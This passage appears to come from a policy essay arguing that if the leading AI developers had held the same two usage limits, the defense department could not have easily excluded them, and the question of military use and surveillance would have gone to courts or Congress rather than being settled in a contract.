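If all four developers had kept the same two limits, exclusion would have been a much weaker threat. The government found it hard to do without even one of them. The military used Claude in the war with Iran, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos within weeks of the designation. Excluding all four companies would have left the department without any of the leading American models. The developers would not have needed a pact, which might have broken antitrust law, if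 each had refused independently and expected the others to refuse too.

Even with a shared limit, the companies would not have made the final decision. Hegseth could have tried to use the Defense Production Act, and Congress could have passed a law requiring them to supply the military. But Hegseth would have had to defend using the Act in court, and Congress would have had to vote on whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Either way, public officials would have had to answer openly for the decision, which is what the government said it wanted. Because a rival was willing to supply the military, the department could settle the question in a contract instead.
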